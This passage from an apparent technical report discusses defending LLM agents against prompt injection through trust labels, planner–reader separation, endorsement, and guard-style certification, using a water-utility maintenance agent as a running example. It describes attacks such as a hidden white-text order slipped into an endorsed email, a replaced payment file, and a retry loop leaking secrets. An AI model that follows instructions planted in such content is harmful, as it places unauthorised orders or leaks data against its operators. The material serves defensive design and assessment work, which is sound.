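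If the text should lead to an action, the utility can divide the message between software and a person. For a recall notice, the reader would return only a part number from the catalogue, the fixed answer "possible recall" and a reference to the original email. Ordinary software would use these to open a draft work order, and the engineer would read the notice and check it with the manufacturer.

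Some important values, such as bank account numbers, are neither prose nor choices from a short list. In Girrens and Wang's example, an invoice lists a false bank account but contains no instruction for a detector to find. The utility can compare the account number with the employee-confirmed one in its own supplier records and refuse to pay if they differ. This check uses trusted information from outside the message and does not require guessing the sender's intentions.

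The hardest case is a planner that must read the text itself, for example to turn a repair procedure in a manual into a sequence of work orders. The utility can let it read the manual in a separate branch with no access to the ordering or work-order systems, and treat the result as a proposal that needs an endorsement before it moves into the action zone. Garby, Gordon and Sands (*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, 2026) make endorsement an explicit command in a small programming language for agents, so that a reviewer can find every place where untrusted data gains influence. They criticise systems that build such exceptions into their general rules, because a reviewer looking at one run cannot tell an intended exception from a leak.

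An endorsement records who accepted the risk but doesn't make the text safer. If the utility wanted its agent to read a recall notice overnight and shut down pump 4 without waking an engineer, it would be relying on the model's resistance and a detector. Calling the engineer on duty would be slower, but the engineer could find out whether the recall was real.

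## What does separation cost an agent in usefulness?

Strict rules outside the model block actions based on where data came from. Most of the emails that the maintenance agent reads are genuine, so these rules block legitimate work as well as attacks. FIDES's policies, for example, reduced the number of tasks completed. Much of this loss occurs because trust labels can be lowered but not raised.

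### Two quotations and the agent is stuck

Suppose the water utility doesn't divide its agent into a planner and a reader, and relies on labels alone. The model's context then has one label, which combines a list of permitted readers, as in FIDES, with a trust level that falls as in Biba's low-water mark. The utility's two policies let the agent order parts and file work orders only while its context is trusted, and email only people on the list. An engineer asks the agent to compare quotations for new seals from suppliers A and B, order the cheaper seals, turn down the other supplier and file a work order to have them fitted.

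| After the agent reads | Trust | Who may read the context | What the agent may still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer's request | Trusted | Engineer, A, B | Order, file work orders, email A or B |
| The utility's record of pump 4 | Trusted | Engineer, A, B | The same |
| A's quotation | Untrusted | Engineer, A | Email A |
| B's quotation | Untrusted | Engineer | Answer the engineer |

The agent now knows which seals are cheaper but can't order them, although nobody has attacked it. If it checks the prices against the utility's own records and they match, a person would trust the quotations more, but the agent's label doesn't change. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that no sequence of further reads can clear such a block, because each read leaves the label unchanged or lowers it. Starting a fresh context would restore the agent's powers but lose the comparison, which is the restart that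 Biba disliked.

Programmers had this problem long before language models. Research on secrecy usually calls it label creep, and there the label rises instead of falling because it measures how restricted the data is. *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems* (2015) describes label creep as common in systems that track labels while a program runs. The label rises until the program can no longer do anything useful. LIO, one such system, addresses this by letting the label rise only during one part of the computation and returning the result as a sealed, labelled value.

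*An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript* (2019) found that label creep increased steadily in most of the real programs it measured, and that stricter tracking caused more of it. Label creep is harder to limit in an agent. Software can follow individual variables through a program, but any word in a model's context may have influenced its answer, so a cautious system has to give the answer the most restrictive label in the context.

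Dividing the work among several agents helps a little. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated tasks of 20 tool calls in which an agent that touched sensitive data kept a sensitive label. With five agents and four calls that introduced such data, the share of calls that became sensitive was about 5 percentage points higher when everything went through a central orchestrator than when agents were linked directly, because the orchestrator picked up labels and passed them on. But linking every agent to every other takes 10 links for five agents and 190 for twenty, and the owner has to monitor each one. Keeping the sensitive tools with a few agents also helped. No arrangement prevented the loss altogether, and the paper concludes that agents need a controlled way to relax labels. The simulation contained no language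 model and counted sensitive calls rather than failed tasks, so it is better evidence of how labels spread than of how much work an owner would lose.

### When the next step is in the document

The five-zone design described earlier would handle the quotations. The planner writes a plan to compare the two documents and order from the winner, the reader returns only "A" or "B", and a policy accepts that one bit. This works because the engineer's request already contains the whole plan.

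Now suppose the engineer asks the agent to do whatever the manufacturer's latest service bulletin requires for pump 4. One bulletin might require a new part, another a month of vibration readings, and a third an immediate shutdown. The planner can't write the steps without knowing what the bulletin says. It could write a branch for every action the utility can think of, but the bulletin's author could then use branch steering to choose among all the agent's powers. A shorter list would be safer, but the agent would fail whenever a bulletin required an action that wasn't on it.

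Zhou and Zhang treat this as a basic difficulty of controlling agents, since users often hand over authority before the plan is complete. They distinguish between a document supplying facts that inform a decision and a document granting permission. A document should never grant permission just by entering the agent's context. This distinction is hard to maintain with the service bulletin, because the facts it supplies are things the utility ought to do.

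### What multi-level systems ran into

Governments have tried to keep information of every classification in one system, with a label on each item. Staff with different clearances can then work together, and nobody has to keep copies of the same document on several networks. A single agent that may read everything has a similar appeal. But the Australian Signals Directorate judged in 2021 that systems that mix classifications are "necessarily complex with numerous unbounded risks".

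Every label has to stay correct for as long as the information exists. An analyst might copy a newspaper's paragraph about road conditions into a SECRET report, and a colleague might later copy that paragraph out of the report. A cautious system marks the second copy SECRET, although anyone can buy the newspaper. After some years, much of the archive carries labels that are too high. The opposite error is worse, because a single program that drops a label when it copies a file can expose a secret to everyone with a lower clearance.

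Labelling documents too high creates a need for exceptions, in which someone removes the sensitive parts of a document and decides that the rest can move to a lower level. The Australian Signals Directorate says this person should know the subject well enough to judge what can be released, and warns that people become even less reliable at finding hidden content when the material is longer or arrives more often. A system that needs many exceptions therefore gets worse decisions on each one.

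If the official route is too slow, people find another. The directorate warns that users may carry data across an air gap without controls. *Design choices for productive, secure, data-intensive research at scale in the cloud* (2019) similarly reports that systematically overrating the sensitivity of research data increases the risk because it encourages workarounds.

An engineer whose maintenance agent keeps refusing to act on a supplier's email can easily get around the restriction by copying the email into the request. The request counts as trusted, so the planner treats the supplier's text as having the engineer's full authority, including the hidden paragraph if the copy preserved it. No label would record that the text had been copied from the email. An owner who makes the rules stricter has to expect engineers to do this more often.

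Governments mostly gave up on using a single system for all classifications. They kept a separate network for each classification and allowed exceptions to the separation only through guards. This arrangement requires duplicate systems and makes transfers slow, but governments know where the exceptions are.

### Three attempts to recover the lost work

SPA, Prudentia and APPA all keep the labels and differ in what happens when a label would block something useful.

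SPA is the strictest. Like CaMeL, it fixes the complete plan before any tool runs, but ordinary software also works out the label of every value and every branch before then. If an untrusted value would reach a tool that requires trusted input, SPA rejects the whole plan. The planner gets no explanation and no second attempt, so even a plan that needs only one small correction fails completely. Girrens and Wang chose this to prevent anyone from adjusting an unsafe plan until it passes, and guards keep their low-side senders uninformed for the same reason.

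On AgentDojo's single-request tasks, the label checks stopped about 53% of all runs and lowered task completion by 24 percentage points. They prevented four successful attacks out of 949. The prevented attacks were three unauthorised bank transfers and a changed password, which are serious enough that the checks may still be worthwhile. The tests used injections from the benchmark, not an attacker who adapted to SPA, so the checks might prevent more attacks in practice. Girrens and Wang say SPA rejects legitimate work partly because it has no endorsement mechanism.

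*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces Prudentia, which builds on FIDES but shows the planner the labels and the policy for each tool. A FIDES planner doesn't know the policies, so it may open an email it didn't need to read and lose its powers for the rest of the task. Prudentia's planner has to state why it needs to open a hidden text, and which tools it will call afterwards, before it does so. If the engineer had fully specified an order, the maintenance agent could place it first and open the supplier's email only when all it had left to do was answer the engineer.

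If privileged actions remain, Prudentia can ask the user to endorse the text. If none remain, it opens the text without asking and accepts the lower label.

Kolluri and colleagues also object that published comparisons measure lost usefulness against an unprotected agent working unsupervised, which no one should allow. In practice, products such as GitHub Copilot ask for approval before actions with real effects. They therefore counted how many tasks an agent finishes without asking anyone. With GPT-5, an ordinary agent that needed approval for every such action finished 35.1% of AgentDojo's tasks without asking, compared with 57.1% for FIDES and 72.7% for Prudentia. By this measure, separation makes the agent more useful. When tasks finished with at most one question to the user were included, Prudentia reached 79.5%.

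The benefit depends on the model. With the older GPT-4o, Prudentia finished fewer tasks on its own than FIDES (42.5% against 50.3%) and asked the user about three times as many questions. The extra planning also takes time and costs money, though a few cents per task matters little if the agent saves an engineer ten minutes.

When a policy blocks a call, APPA searches the remedies that the owner has registered and gives the agent a list of those that would work. The agent may need to complete a required step first, such as logging a clearance. An authorised person or program could approve that one call, or a trusted function could remove the sensitive part of the data. The agent could also do the reading in a temporary branch, much as LIO confined the rise to one part of a computation.

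Kravchenko and colleagues tested this on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office scenarios in which the agent has to do something else after a risky read. In one, it checks a confidential personnel file and then sends a routine email to the whole company, which would be forbidden if the label had fallen. APPA completed nearly as many tasks as unprotected agents. When the researchers removed the branches, the completion rate with one model fell from 88% to 56.5%, and without the remedies it fell to 35%. No attack succeeded in either case, so the recovery steps made the agent more useful without a measured loss of security.

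However, APPA's developers designed Bench-Corp to exercise these mechanisms. On AgentThreatBench, a suite that others wrote, APPA's task completion rate was 14 to 28 percentage points lower than the unprotected agent's. Part of that gap comes from the scoring. In the memory-poisoning tests, roughly half of APPA's failures were on tasks where correct answers in a fixed format tended to lack the exact phrase the scorer required.

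| System and benchmark | Tasks completed | Successful attacks | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPA, AgentDojo | 29.0% (53.0% without label checks) | 0% (0.4%) | Not reported |
| SPA, linked AgentDojo requests | 35.3% (62.5% without label checks) | 0.2% (0.3%) | Not reported |
| Prudentia with GPT-5, AgentDojo | 72.7% without human help (FIDES 57.1%) | 0%, assuming users reject attacks | With GPT-4o, 3.9 to 6.3 US cents per task (0.4 to 1.1 with labels alone) |
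| Prudentia, WASP | 50.0% to 85.4% (25.0% to 72.9% unprotected) | 0% (14.6% to 61.1%) | About the same number of turns |
| APPA, Bench-Corp | 87% to 91% (88% to 93% unprotected) | 0% (30% to 38%) | Not reported |
| APPA, AgentThreatBench | 64.2% to 76.7% (83.3% to 97.5% unprotected) | 0% (11.7% to 66.7%) | Not reported |

The results in each row come from different models, tasks and attacks, so they can't be used to rank the systems. WASP tests agents that use websites, and its results overstate Prudentia's performance because the tasks were to post a comment or vote for a post, which never required the agent to open the untrusted text. The service bulletin would be a much harder test.

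### What an endorsement lets in

Endorsement is the most powerful of these remedies. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email that lists ten jobs, each needing a privileged action. The agent loses its trusted label when it reads the email, so it has to ask the user ten times. If the user endorses the email by vouching for it once, the agent can do all ten jobs alone.

Suppose the pump manufacturer sends the utility such a list, with ten checks to make after a seal change. Someone has tampered with the email and added an eleventh item, an order for forty replacement kits, in white text. The engineer sees only the ten checks, finds them sensible and endorses the email. The agent then treats the eleventh item as trusted too. If the agent had asked for approval of each action, the engineer would have seen the order for the kits as a separate question. Endorsement spares the engineer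 nine questions on the genuine checks, but one mistaken answer can authorise everything in the document.

A better screen would help, such as one that shows the text exactly as the model receives it, but Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of these screens to future work. They also decided against a matching exception for secrets, which would let the user declare private data free to share. They prefer to ask about each message because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on who receives it and why.

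Some designs let a model decide whether an output can be released. In the system that *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes, the agent's whole context becomes protected once it reads one protected record, and a separate model call then judges whether a proposed output is unrelated to the protected records. The paper reports very low leakage but acknowledges that a wrong judgement could release private data. *Agent libOS* (2026) takes the more cautious position that a model may veto an action or refer it to someone else, but may never permit one that the rules forbid, so an attacker who fools the model must still get past the rules.

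Every exception lets untrusted data regain influence, so an owner can judge how much separation an agent has by counting the privileged actions that depended on an exception. The number of rules is a poor measure, because a single rule such as "Trust all email from the manufacturer" admits every message that anyone sends from the manufacturer's mailbox. If the maintenance agent takes 1,000 privileged actions a month and 20 of them depend on an exception, the labels protected the other 980. If 700 do, the agent mostly acts on suppliers' emails, though the utility has a record of who approved this.

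That record still has some value. APPA's log links every call that would otherwise have broken a policy to the decision that allowed it. Kravchenko and colleagues advise owners to audit these decisions and to give each approver as narrow a mandate as possible. An auditor at the utility could read a sample of endorsed emails in full and trace what the agent did after each one. If the engineers had endorsed every email the agent showed them, the auditor would have reason to doubt that they were reading the emails.

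### Is the lost work worth it?

People who want agents to read freely have a strong case. Anyone who could specify every step in advance could write an ordinary program instead of using a language model. And if an agent refuses half its work, engineers will be tempted to paste emails into their requests, which would lose the utility the protection as well as the work.

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) lets agents read anything but restricts what each one may do, with which data, for what purpose and to which destinations. An agent that delegates part of its task can delegate only part of its authority. In a study of 90 multi-turn runs, the leakage rate fell from 84.4% to 20%, and the agents completed all their tasks. But Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no monitor that ignores the content and quantity of data can stop a leak to a destination that the agent may use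 and an outsider can observe. A supplier's mailbox is such a destination, and the maintenance agent has to be able to email suppliers.

Those who would accept this loss of usefulness point out that a person can do a blocked task later, but nobody can undo a burst main. Kolluri and colleagues argue that security-critical uses can't rely entirely on defences that only make an attack less likely to succeed.

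The two sides disagree less once the stakes are specified. Suppose that strict labels stop 300 of the agent's 1,000 tasks a year, and an engineer needs ten minutes to do each one by hand. The extra work takes 50 hours, which costs £3,000 at £60 an hour, so the labels are worth having if they prevent more than £3,000 of damage a year. A single false shutdown of a pumping station could easily cost more than that. If the agent only drafts replies for an engineer to check, the damage may well be smaller, and free reading is probably the better choice. The utility has no good figure for the number of attacks, which is the weak point of the calculation.

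Blocking an action can be dangerous too. If the manufacturer really does recall the seals at three in the morning, a strict rule leaves pump 4 running. The utility can reduce this risk by always allowing the agent to ring the engineer on duty, however low its label has fallen. An attacker who gained control of that action could wake the engineer but not stop the pump.

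## Could an agent's separation be certified as a guard is?

So far, the water utility has had to judge for itself whether its maintenance agent's boundaries work, but an insurer or a regulator might not want to take its word. Buyers of plant equipment and guards have the same problem with their suppliers and often rely on certification, in which an independent body checks a product, a way of working or a whole site against set requirements and records the result.

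### Four certificates for one pumping station

ISASecure is the certification programme of ISA, the engineers' association that develops IEC 62443. It writes the rules and leaves the checking to accredited certification bodies. Its schemes cover four subjects:

| Subject | Part of IEC 62443 | ISASecure scheme | At the pumping station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development process | 4-1 | SDLA | How the controller's manufacturer designs, tests and patches its products |
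| Component | 4-2 | CSA | The pump controller |
| System | 3-3 | SSA | A complete control system from one supplier |
| Operating site | 2-1, 2-4, 3-2 and 3-3 | ACSSA | The station as the utility runs it |

According to ISASecure's *Building Secure Foundations and Strengthening Your Business Relationships through ISA/IEC 62443 Certifications*, assessors of a development process look at threat modelling, secure coding, change control and vulnerability handling. Even this certificate has narrow limits. The one held by Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, a US maker of power-grid equipment, covers the whole company but only the stated versions of its process.

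A good process makes mistakes rarer, but it doesn't show that a particular controller checks passwords properly. For a component certificate, evaluators therefore test functions such as logins, encryption and logging. They also review the product's instructions and try to break in.

A system certificate covers several components that one supplier supports as a whole. The supplier chooses a security level for each zone, and the evaluator checks that the zone has the functions that level requires. The evaluator also examines the supplier's development records and scans every component for known vulnerabilities. ISASecure's *System Security Assurance (SSA) Certification* explains that the certificate lists each zone with its level and applies to a particular version of the system in particular layouts. Separate procedures extend the certificate to later versions.

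None of these certificates covers what the utility does with the equipment after buying it. Steve Mustard, a past president of ISA, says the long-standing gap has been the lack of an independent way to assure that a facility was secure. The site scheme, which took effect on 17 February 2026, is meant to fill that gap. Evaluators authorised by ISASecure start with the owner's risk assessment, because the zones and target levels determine which functions the site needs. If the pump controller has a certificate, they can accept that it supports individual passwords and go straight to checking whether the utility uses them. Such an evaluation could have found the default passwords at the Polish wind farms.

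The owner can choose an inspection, which ends in a report, or a certificate, which lasts three years and requires periodic checks. ISASecure's *Automation and Control System Security Assurance (ACSSA) Certification* lists a $3,000 registration fee for the certificate, presumably not including the evaluators' work. The owner chooses the equipment to be evaluated and the target levels.

### How a guard gets onto a classified network

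In the United States, an office of the NSA sets the requirements for guards that protect classified information and oversees their testing (NSA, *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*). An agency that wants a guard should first check whether an approved one will do, perhaps with modifications. Adam (2024) warns in *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a US defence department presentation, that building a new guard takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars.

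Owl Cyber Defense's *Cross Domain Solution Assessment & Authorization*, an account by a company that makes guards, follows a new product through the process:

1. **Design review.** The maker matches its design to the security requirements, and the NSA office reviews the documents. Agreeing on the design is typically the longest stage.
2. **Laboratory assessment.** An approved laboratory spends six to nine months testing the guard's functions and trying to break in. The result is a technical risk rating.
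3. **Approved list.** The NSA office adds the guard to its list of approved products. Adam notes that agencies may deploy only guards on this list.
4. **Site assessment.** Testers examine the guard again after engineers have installed it, configured it and connected it to the systems it will serve.
5. **Authorisation.** A responsible official considers the technical rating together with the risks from the data and from the partner at the other end, then formally accepts the remaining risk.

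The navy's guard for ship reports could therefore be on the approved list and still lack permission to connect to the coastguard. According to Owl Cyber Defense, authorisation usually covers only one type of implementation.

The checks continue after installation. Adam lists annual reaccreditation and regular patching, and the NSA office updates its Raise the Bar requirements every year. The amount of testing depends on the change. A full assessment covers every feature, including those the customer doesn't plan to use, while a delta assessment covers everything that has changed since the last test. A regression assessment checks the repairs that followed a failed test. The department has separate tests for a guard's rule set and for single components of a filter pipeline.

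In January 2022, the White House's *National Security Memorandum/NSM–8* (2022) added duties for agencies that already operated guards connected to national security systems. They had to keep an inventory of these guards, archive logs that investigators could use, and confirm that the latest authorised patches were installed. They also had to report their plans and progress in upgrading to versions that met Raise the Bar, and whether a lack of money was delaying the work. This requirement suggests that some guards in service did not meet the current rules.

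An agency also had to report any break-in on a network that hosted a guard, even if the intruder reached only the low side. An agency head could exempt certain systems but had to explain to the NSA why the extra risk was acceptable.

President Trump rescinded the memorandum on 12 June 2026, as HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems* (2026) reports. Its replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), keeps the NSA in charge of testing products for approval and gave an interagency committee 90 days to decide which directives issued under the old memorandum to keep. The National Law Review told companies that supply guards to expect updated standards.

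### A British assessment without a pass mark

The UK's NCSC uses a method called Principles-Based Assurance. In *Making Principles Based Assurance a reality*, Duncan A describes how it breaks each security principle into claims that an assessor can check. For the ship-report guard, one principle might be that the guard protects the high side from attacks through content. A claim under it might be that every message passes through the transformation step, and the evidence could be test results and a code inspection.

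If the evidence contradicts a claim or supports only part of it, the assessor records a risk that the product has not been shown to manage. The buyer then has to manage that risk. For example, if the guard's maker could not show that the image reader resets after each file, the navy might decide to use the guard only for ship reports.

Manufacturers may do the assessment themselves or use a test facility that the NCSC has approved. If they use a facility, they can get a certificate, but it confirms only that the facility carried out a recognised assessment. The NCSC's *Principles Based Assurance for Technology Assurance* says the method never gives just a pass or a fail. A product with many serious risks could therefore have a certificate, so the buyer has to read the risk statement. RISCS's *Assurance by Principle* (2024), a research report on the method, recommended that the NCSC examine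 real purchases to find out whether buyers understand these statements and weigh the evidence well.

NCC Group's *Strengthening cross-domain product assurance to support Acubed IT’s entry into international markets* (2026) describes such an assessment of a British product that moves data between classification levels. The work took several months. Before it began, the company's engineers knew much of the detail about the product's security, but the company had not documented it in a form that customers could use to assess risk. NCC Group carried out the assessment and presents it as a success, so the account is also advertising.

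A buyer should also check which claims the assessors used. The Acubed assessment was part of Cyber Resilience Testing, a service that covers how well a product withstands attacks through its public connections. The NCSC's *Product Cyber Resilience Testing (CRT) Assurance Principles and Claims* (2025) excludes how well a product does its job, even if that job is security, and refers makers to other services for this. A guard assessed only against these claims could get a reassuring risk statement before anyone had tested whether its filters stop malware.

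### The part of the agent that a laboratory could test

A laboratory testing a guard can assume every message from the low side is hostile. It could make the same assumption when testing the maintenance agent's exchange zone, which contains the ordinary program that runs the tool calls and applies the utility's rules. The testers would replace the planner and reader with a program that behaves as badly as the conduits allow.

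This hostile program could send all 256 permitted combinations of part, quantity and urgency, followed by thousands of malformed answers. It could submit a plan that stops pump 4 without asking an engineer, or one that copies supplier A's prices into an email to supplier B. The testers would watch only what comes out of the exchange zone. The product fails if an order over £2,000 or an unapproved pump shutdown gets through. They would also look for ways to bypass the exchange zone, such as a copy of the ordering password that the planner's software could read.

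These tests don't use a language model, so the results would still apply if the utility changed its model. The tests would show whether the rules hold even when the planner and reader behave as badly as possible.

ISASecure's system certificate would suit the result. It could cover version 1.9 of the exchange program in a five-zone layout, and list integrity levels of 1 for the reading zone and 3 for the action zone. A buyer would then know that the designers expect attackers to fool the agent's reading component.

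The approval would cover one stated use, such as ordering parts and filing work orders for pump maintenance. If the utility later connected the agent to its customers' accounts, the old tests would not show whether the rules protect those accounts.

A second utility that bought the same product would also need its own site assessment. The utility might label its whole stock database as trusted, including entries from suppliers' delivery notes, and no laboratory test of the exchange program could reveal that. A site assessor would check the labels, try to reach forbidden destinations through the gateway and look at who can change the rules. Anthropic's test environments in 2026 failed because of a configuration mistake, the kind of fault a site assessment can find.

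The maintenance agent would have difficulty meeting one condition of ISASecure's site scheme, which is that the owner must be fully accountable for managing and maintaining all hardware and software in the system, and for every outside connection. A utility that rents its model from a cloud provider can't claim this for its planner and reader. It could draw the system's border around the exchange and action zones and treat the models as an outside service, accepting from them only what the conduits permit. But the provider would still see every email and price that the models process, so the assessors would have to consider the utility's contract with the provider when judging secrecy.

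The rules for reassessing guards would also be useful, because changes to an agent differ greatly in what they affect. If the certificate covered only the exchange program and its rules, the utility might sort them like this:

| Change | What to assess again |
|---|---|
| The provider updates the model | Nothing under the certificate, but the utility should check that the agent still does its work |
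| The utility raises the spending limit to £5,000 | The rule set and the risk assessment |
| The utility adds a tool | The tool's labels and policies, and every path to it |
| The utility lets the reader return free text | The conduit and every component that receives the text |
| Someone publishes a new way to attack such programs | The unchanged program, against the new attack |

Japan's product certification scheme already treats the last case separately. IPA's *JISEC-Assurance Continuity* describes one procedure that extends a certificate after small changes to a product, and another that reassesses an unchanged product because attacks have changed.

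The engineers who approve shutdowns need testing too. An assessment might rest on the claim that an engineer reads the original email before stopping a pump. RISCS advises organisations to base such arguments on how people actually work, rather than turning an assumption about their behaviour into a rule and blaming them for breaking it. The manual would be poor evidence for this claim. The approval log would be much better, because it would show how often engineers opened the email and how long they looked at it.

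### What a proof can add

The testers can try all 256 short messages but not every plan, because plans can be of any length. A mathematical proof can cover every plan, and Garby and colleagues offer one for LLMbda, their small programming language for agents. Every step of an LLMbda program passes on the data's trust and secrecy labels. The main theorem is a form of noninterference, meaning that data with a restricted label cannot affect results that lack that label.

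Suppose the maintenance agent runs twice with the same request from the engineer, reading a genuine email in one run and a hostile one in the other. An observer sees only trusted results, such as orders, and tries to work out which email the agent read. Because a language model's output is partly random, two runs may differ even with the same email, so the theorem compares probabilities.

Let μ(*r*) be the probability that a run with the genuine email ends in the trusted result *r*, and let ν(*r*) be the same for the hostile email. Each set of probabilities can add up to less than 1, because some runs never finish, for instance when a policy blocks them. The theorem guarantees that a third set of probabilities ω exists, which adds up to at most 1 and satisfies

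μ(*r*) ≤ ω(*r*) and ν(*r*) ≤ ω(*r*) for every *r*.

If all runs finish, μ and ν each add up to 1, which leaves no room for a difference, so they must be identical. The hostile email then has no effect on the orders. If some runs stop early, the difference between μ and ν is limited:

½ Σ |μ(*r*) − ν(*r*)| ≤ ½ (share of genuine runs that stop + share of hostile runs that stop).

When 2% of the genuine runs and 10% of the hostile runs stop, the left side is at most 0.06. An attacker can influence whether a run finishes, but not what a finished run orders.

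The proof uses an imaginary second version of the language that skips any step that depends on untrusted data and substitutes an empty value. This version never reads the email, so it gives the same probabilities, ω, for both runs. It also produces each visible result at least as often as the real version, because a run can't get stuck at a skipped step.

The theorem does not assume that the model is honest or resistant to injection. The proof treats the model as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a conversation, and the theorem holds for every such rule. If a model writes code after reading the supplier's email, the code inherits the email's untrusted label. A tool that requires trusted input will reject the code, however convincing the email was.

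Garby and colleagues wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They also wrote the interpreter in Lean, so the theorems apply to the program that calls the model. An auditor of CaMeL, by contrast, has to work out the exact rules from its Python code.

An assessor would still have to check the theorem's assumptions at the utility:

- Developers must label every source correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool. If they label the mailbox as trusted, the theorem protects nobody from its contents.
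- The theorem treats tools and data sources as part of the program, while the utility's real ordering system lies outside it.
- Each response must depend only on the current conversation and chance. A provider whose service remembered earlier conversations could carry an attacker's text into a conversation that the software believes to be clean.
- The theorem allows a small leak each time a run stops, so the software that restarts failed runs matters.

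Garby and colleagues found a weakness in CaMeL that a certificate for its interpreter alone would miss. The interpreter checks policies, but the loop that retries after a failure runs outside it. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, such as whether an account holds more than a certain sum. One blocked attempt reveals at most one bit, but an attacker who can cause many attempts could extract the entire secret. LLMbda's agent avoids this by testing its plan in a simulation of the outside world until the plan works, and only then running it on real data.

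Endorsement also narrows the guarantee, because once a program declares an email trusted, the theorem no longer rules out the email's influence on orders. But a second theorem shows that endorsement cannot cause secrets to leak, because LLMbda keeps the labels for trust and secrecy independent. If the utility's engineer endorsed a hostile email, the agent might order the wrong parts, but the secrecy rules would still hold.

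Garby and colleagues tested their agent on 16 banking tasks with nine attacks each, using three models and three runs per combination. Two of the 1,296 attacks succeeded, both on a task in which the user asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file. The plan endorsed the file's contents, so the software correctly allowed the payment to the attacker. Without endorsement, the software would have blocked the attack, but also every genuine payment of this kind.

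### Where the procedure breaks down

A laboratory can't assess the reader and planner the way it can assess the exchange program. It can test a latitude field at −90, at 90 and just beyond both, then read the few lines of code that check it and be confident about the values in between. But it can't list all the responses a model might give to an email, or infer from a thousand harmless responses that a slightly different email would also get a harmless one.

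A laboratory can test an agent against a sample of attacks, but a sample supports only modest claims. If *n* independent attacks all fail, the true success rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. To show a rate below one in 1,000, the laboratory would need to run about 3,000 attacks and see all of them fail. Even then, the result would apply only to attacks like those in the sample, and an attacker could try other kinds.

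Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of their 144 combinations of task and attack, the plan would never contain the action the attacker needed, so the attack was bound to fail whatever the email contained. One model resisted every attack in 141 runs of the 47 harder combinations. But these were three runs of each combination, and repeating the same attack adds less evidence than the total number of runs suggests, so the researchers conclude only that the true resistance rate is probably at least 92.4%. A laboratory that reported a single score for all 144 combinations would make the agent look better tested than it was.

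Timing is another obstacle, because a laboratory assessment takes six to nine months, and a provider that updates its model every two months would release three or four updates in that time. Guards change too, but their makers can describe each change, so assessors can concentrate on the new code in a delta assessment. Retraining a model may alter billions of parameters at once, and no one can identify which behaviour stayed the same. The utility could keep using the version that the laboratory tested, but only until the provider withdraws it, and it would miss any improvement in resistance.

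Injection tests also lack an agreed counterpart to IEC 62443's security levels. Part 3-3 lists the functions that a system needs at each level, so an evaluator can check, for example, whether the system asks for a second proof of identity. No comparable list shows which functions make a model resistant to a skilled attacker. A test result such as "5% of attacks succeeded" means little unless the reader knows how many attempts the attackers had, what they knew about the defences and whether they saw the agent's responses.

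A laboratory could define its own grades, for example resistance to a week's work by two experts with unlimited attempts. But once someone publishes a program that automates the experts' method, an attacker with few skills can run it. The grade would then overstate the protection, even though the model had not changed.

Even the exchange program could be perfectly certified and still let an attack through. The weekly order of four unnecessary kits at £450 each obeys every rule in the earlier example, so a laboratory would confirm that the program was right to allow it. The file that specified whom Garby and colleagues' agent should pay is a similar case. One such attack succeeded in the CaMeL developers' own tests, and they placed it outside the threats their system covers.

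Guards also have this problem, since a correctly built guard will pass a smuggler's false position. Their process deals with it by having an official at the site consider the data and the partner as well as the technical rating. A laboratory can't make that judgment about the maintenance agent on the utility's behalf. Somebody at the utility would have to ask whether £2,000 is a sensible limit, how many such orders can go through in a month, and what happens if an attacker takes over a supplier's mailbox.

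### Certify the limits or the resistance?

A certification body could respond to these difficulties by certifying only the enforcement program and treating the model as hostile. The certificate would remain valid when the model is updated, and a proof could support part of it. An insurer could also use it to work out the most an attacker could spend. If the program allows at most ten orders a day and £2,000 per order, an attacker with full control of the models can spend no more than £20,000 a day, and only with approved suppliers.

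This approach helps less when the agent needs wide powers. If the rules let it write freely to suppliers, the assessors must assume that a hostile model will send those suppliers everything it knows. If the planner has to read a service bulletin and may then stop pumps, the assessors can certify only that it may stop pumps. The utility would also get no credit for choosing a resistant model, although adaptive attackers succeed far more often against some models than others.

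Certifying measured resistance would reward that choice. It would also cover agents that have to read prose and act on it, which could do little useful work under strict limits. But the result would soon be out of date, and a developer could train its model to resist the attacks the laboratory usually uses without making it much safer against new ones. Passing would also tempt owners to give the agent more power, even though an attacker could keep trying.

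A dated measurement would be less misleading than a pass mark. It would include the model version, a description of the attackers and the number of attempts, and it would expire after a few months. The UK method suits this because it can record incomplete resistance as a risk that the buyer has to manage.

The water utility should use the certified limits to decide which powers the agent gets, and the resistance figures to help choose a model to use within those limits. A wrong resistance figure would then expose the utility to more attempts at false orders, but would not raise the most that an attacker could spend. If the utility used a good test score to justify letting the agent stop pumps on its own, the same error could cut off a district's water.

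### Using the schemes that exist

Principles-Based Assurance would be the easiest existing scheme for an agent's maker to adapt. The NCSC designed it partly for new technology that standards do not yet cover, and Duncan A writes that makers of new products will be able to propose their own claims. The exchange program's maker could claim that values from the reading zone reach the ordering tool only in a permitted format, and offer a proof and the laboratory's tests as evidence.

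The evidence for a further claim, that the reader ignores instructions in emails, would be incomplete, and the assessor should list the remaining risk. One of the NCSC's existing claims is that software validates the data it receives. An assessor should not accept an injection detector as full evidence for that claim.

ISASecure has already adapted IEC 62443 to a new kind of product, internet-connected industrial devices. A joint study found that the existing standards covered 90% of what a certificate for these devices needed. ISASecure added requirements for the rest, removed a few that did not fit, and replaced the four security levels with two tiers, based on levels 2 and 4. It also requires periodic checks on how the supplier maintains the device. A certification scheme for agents could start from the same standards' requirements for logins, logs and restricted data flow, but would need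 new ones for labels, endorsements and what each conduit may carry to a model.

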